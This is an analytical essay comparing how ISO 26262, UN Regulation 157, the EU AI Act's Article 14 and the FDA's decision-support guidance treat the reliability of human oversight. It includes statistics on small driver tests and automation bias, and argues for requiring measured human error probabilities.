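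### Twenty drivers out of twenty

ISO 26262, the main international standard for faults in cars' electronics, has engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous) and *controllability*. Ellims and Monkhouse (2018), in *Agonising Over ASILs*, quote the standard's description of controllability as an estimate of the probability that the driver, or someone else at risk, can gain enough control to avoid the harm. It is roughly 1 minus an HEP, sorted into four classes:

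| Class | Meaning | Drivers who can avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No figure |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult or impossible to control | Less than 90% |

The three ratings combine to give an *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. A fault that could kill someone in everyday driving gets a D if its controllability is rated C3, a C if rated C2 and a B if rated C1. The target for random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours at level D and fewer than one per 10 million at level C. Evidence that drivers can cope with a fault may therefore let a carmaker use hardware that fails ten times as often.

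That evidence can come from a test in RESPONSE 3, a code of practice for driver assistance systems. *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability* (Galaske, Farid and Bengler) describes the procedure. To show that a fault is C2, the carmaker exposes 20 ordinary drivers to it, and all 20 have to cope with it.

If only 85% of all drivers could cope, the chance that 20 out of 20 would do so is .85²⁰, or about 4%. A clean result therefore supports a claim of about 85% controllability at 95% confidence (86%, to be exact), which is less than the 90% that defines C2. Supporting 90% takes 29 drivers without a failure, and supporting 99% takes 299. The chance of passing each test depends on how many drivers can really cope:

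| True share who can cope | 20 drivers | 29 drivers | 299 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4% | 1% | Almost 0 |
| 90% | 12% | 5% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 75% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 97% | 74% |

The larger tests are expensive and fail many good designs. The small test is easier to pass by luck, especially if a carmaker can repeat it. A system that only 85% of drivers can control has an 18% chance of passing at least one of five small tests, so a regulator needs to see the failed tests as well as the successful one.

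Since few companies will test 299 drivers, engineers commonly rely on expert judgement to separate C1 from C2. Galaske and colleagues tested whether experts were more consistent than ordinary drivers. In a BMW simulator, 19 employees who had worked on controllability and 33 people with little or no experience of driver assistance met the same faults, such as an unwanted pull on the steering wheel. When they rated how serious the faults were, the experts' ratings varied about as much as the others'. The experts tended to rate the faults as more serious, which is the safer direction, but Galaske and colleagues conclude that a company can't get equally reliable results from fewer people by using such experts.

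The type of fault matters as much as the number of drivers. Ellims and Monkhouse worked for a company that makes in-wheel electric motors, which can pull a car to one side when they develop a fault. In 89 test runs, drivers generally reacted within half a second, much as they would to a gust of wind. Ellims and Monkhouse think drivers do well when they have learned an automatic response, but that without one, nobody can be sure what they will do after the first half second. A driver feels no jolt when the car overlooks a pedestrian, so good reactions to a steering fault don't show that drivers would respond well to a silent failure.

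The classes also assume an attentive driver, as Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*. That was reasonable when drivers did all the driving. But a test with 20 alert volunteers can't show how inattentive drivers would perform, so for a car that steers itself, a carmaker would have to repeat the test with drivers who had stopped paying attention.

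### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways and signal the driver to take over when necessary. The UK government's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* describes these as the first approved type of system to drive in place of the driver. After this signal, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, in which it slows down and stops. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds.

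Ten seconds is far longer than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in published experiments, though some of those experiments had averages of nearly 20 seconds. The regulation doesn't set a maximum share of drivers who may respond late, but it requires the car to stop if nobody responds and to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. This is close to Bainbridge's advice to make the response automatic when a person can't be expected to manage it. But the car can request a takeover only if it detects that it needs one, so the ten seconds don't help when the car fails without detecting it.

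### Article 14 and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, critical infrastructure and many medical devices. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

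These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments the EU agreed that year delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require companies to measure or estimate a human error probability (HEP). Other articles require them to declare the AI system's accuracy and test it against thresholds set in advance. A company could set one of those thresholds for the share of wrong outputs that its users accept, but it doesn't have to.

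People who are aware of automation bias can also still give in to it, as the trained doctors in Pakistan and the students in Vicente and Matute's experiment showed. A company could therefore meet the duty on awareness with a system whose users still accept most of its mistakes.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage, Article 14 requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person has a 20% chance of confirming a false match and their errors are independent, the chance that both confirm it is 4%. Under THERP's equation for high dependence, the chance is 12%. Checking separately should reduce the dependence, but some may remain because both people compare the same two similar faces.

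### The FDA's guidance on decision support

Under American law, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One criterion excludes software that analyses medical images, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Another requires that the software be meant to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations (quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

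On 6 January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* reports that the new version warns of automation bias, especially when clinicians are short of time, and that software for time-critical decisions is still regulated as a device. The commissioner presented the change as a way to promote AI innovation, but *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the guidance never specifically mentions AI.

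None of the four criteria involves an error rate. A developer has to make independent review possible but doesn't have to show how often clinicians do it or how many mistakes they catch. The hypothetical alert about internal bleeding would probably not qualify for the exemption, because the doctor has to act quickly. A suggestion about a long-term treatment might qualify even if most doctors accepted it without checking.

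For regulated devices, the FDA sometimes asks for evidence about the people who use them. Its guidance on imaging software recommends studies of clinicians reading images with and without the software, which come much closer to measuring human performance directly.

### What counts as evidence

| Rule or method | Figure for the person | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| LOPA | About .1 chance of failing to respond | Custom, with conditions and audits |
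| NRC risk models | Usually .0001 to .1, with a floor of .00001 | Industry averages or a human reliability method |
| ISO 26262 | Four classes | Driver tests or expert judgement |
| UN Regulation 157 | At least ten seconds to respond | A fixed limit and an automatic stop |
| Article 14 | None | Design and information for users |
| FDA guidance on decision support | None | The software's purpose and transparency |

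The lowest HEPs don't have the strongest evidence. An HEP of .0001 in a reactor model usually depends on averages and judgement. A carmaker's test of 20 drivers is too small to support an HEP nearly that low, but the carmaker has at least watched the drivers respond to the fault in question. LOPA's .1 is also rough, but its users claim much less reliability for the operator and attach conditions that an inspector can check.

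### Should a rule require a number?

Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and a hospital wants no more than 1% of patients to get a wrong diagnosis because a doctor accepted the AI's mistake. Doctors then have to catch at least 80% of the mistakes. In the experiments with wrong advice, even the radiology residents, who had one of the lowest error rates, would have caught only about two thirds. The hospital would discover this problem if it had to state a number, but might miss it if it only had to tell doctors about automation bias.

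Requiring a number also forces a company to say what it expects of people. If it claims that a doctor's review makes its AI safe, a regulator can ask how many of the AI's mistakes the doctor will catch, and later check whether the company's estimate was right.

Ellims and Monkhouse consider the emphasis on ASIL ratings misplaced and potentially counterproductive, because a correct rating is no use if the engineers chose the wrong safety goals. They also warn of "salami slicing", in which engineers divide driving situations so finely that each one looks rare enough for a lower rating. A medical software company could do something similar by testing doctors only on the kinds of patients for whom the AI's mistakes are obvious. Even a number from a fair test may be wrong after the next software update.

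Shinde and colleagues propose a partial answer for driverless cars. They would replace the driver's ability to avoid harm with the car's ability to hand control to a backup system. They argue that a success rate alone isn't enough evidence, and that a company should use the lower end of the confidence interval and report the sample size, the conditions and the definition of failure.

The same approach would work for people who use AI. If doctors accept 6 of 20 planted mistakes, the observed rate is 30%, but the company would have to claim an HEP of .51, the 95% upper bound. If they accept 30 of 100, the same rate, it could claim .38. Companies would then have a reason to run larger tests and could not present small ones as precise. If results expired at each major update, companies could not rely on old ones.

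A regulator could also set a default error probability, as LOPA's users do. For AI advice that gives no warning when it is wrong, the default would have to be much higher than .1. The most cautious choice is 1, which is what plants use when they give operators no credit. A company that wanted a lower figure would have to measure it.

A number for the reliability of human oversight is least needed where the machine can make itself safe, as when a car stops because nobody has taken over. An AI that gives a doctor a wrong diagnosis usually has no such fallback, so the patient's safety may depend on whether the doctor notices the error. A number would be most useful there, but neither Article 14 of the EU AI Act nor the FDA's guidance on decision support requires one.
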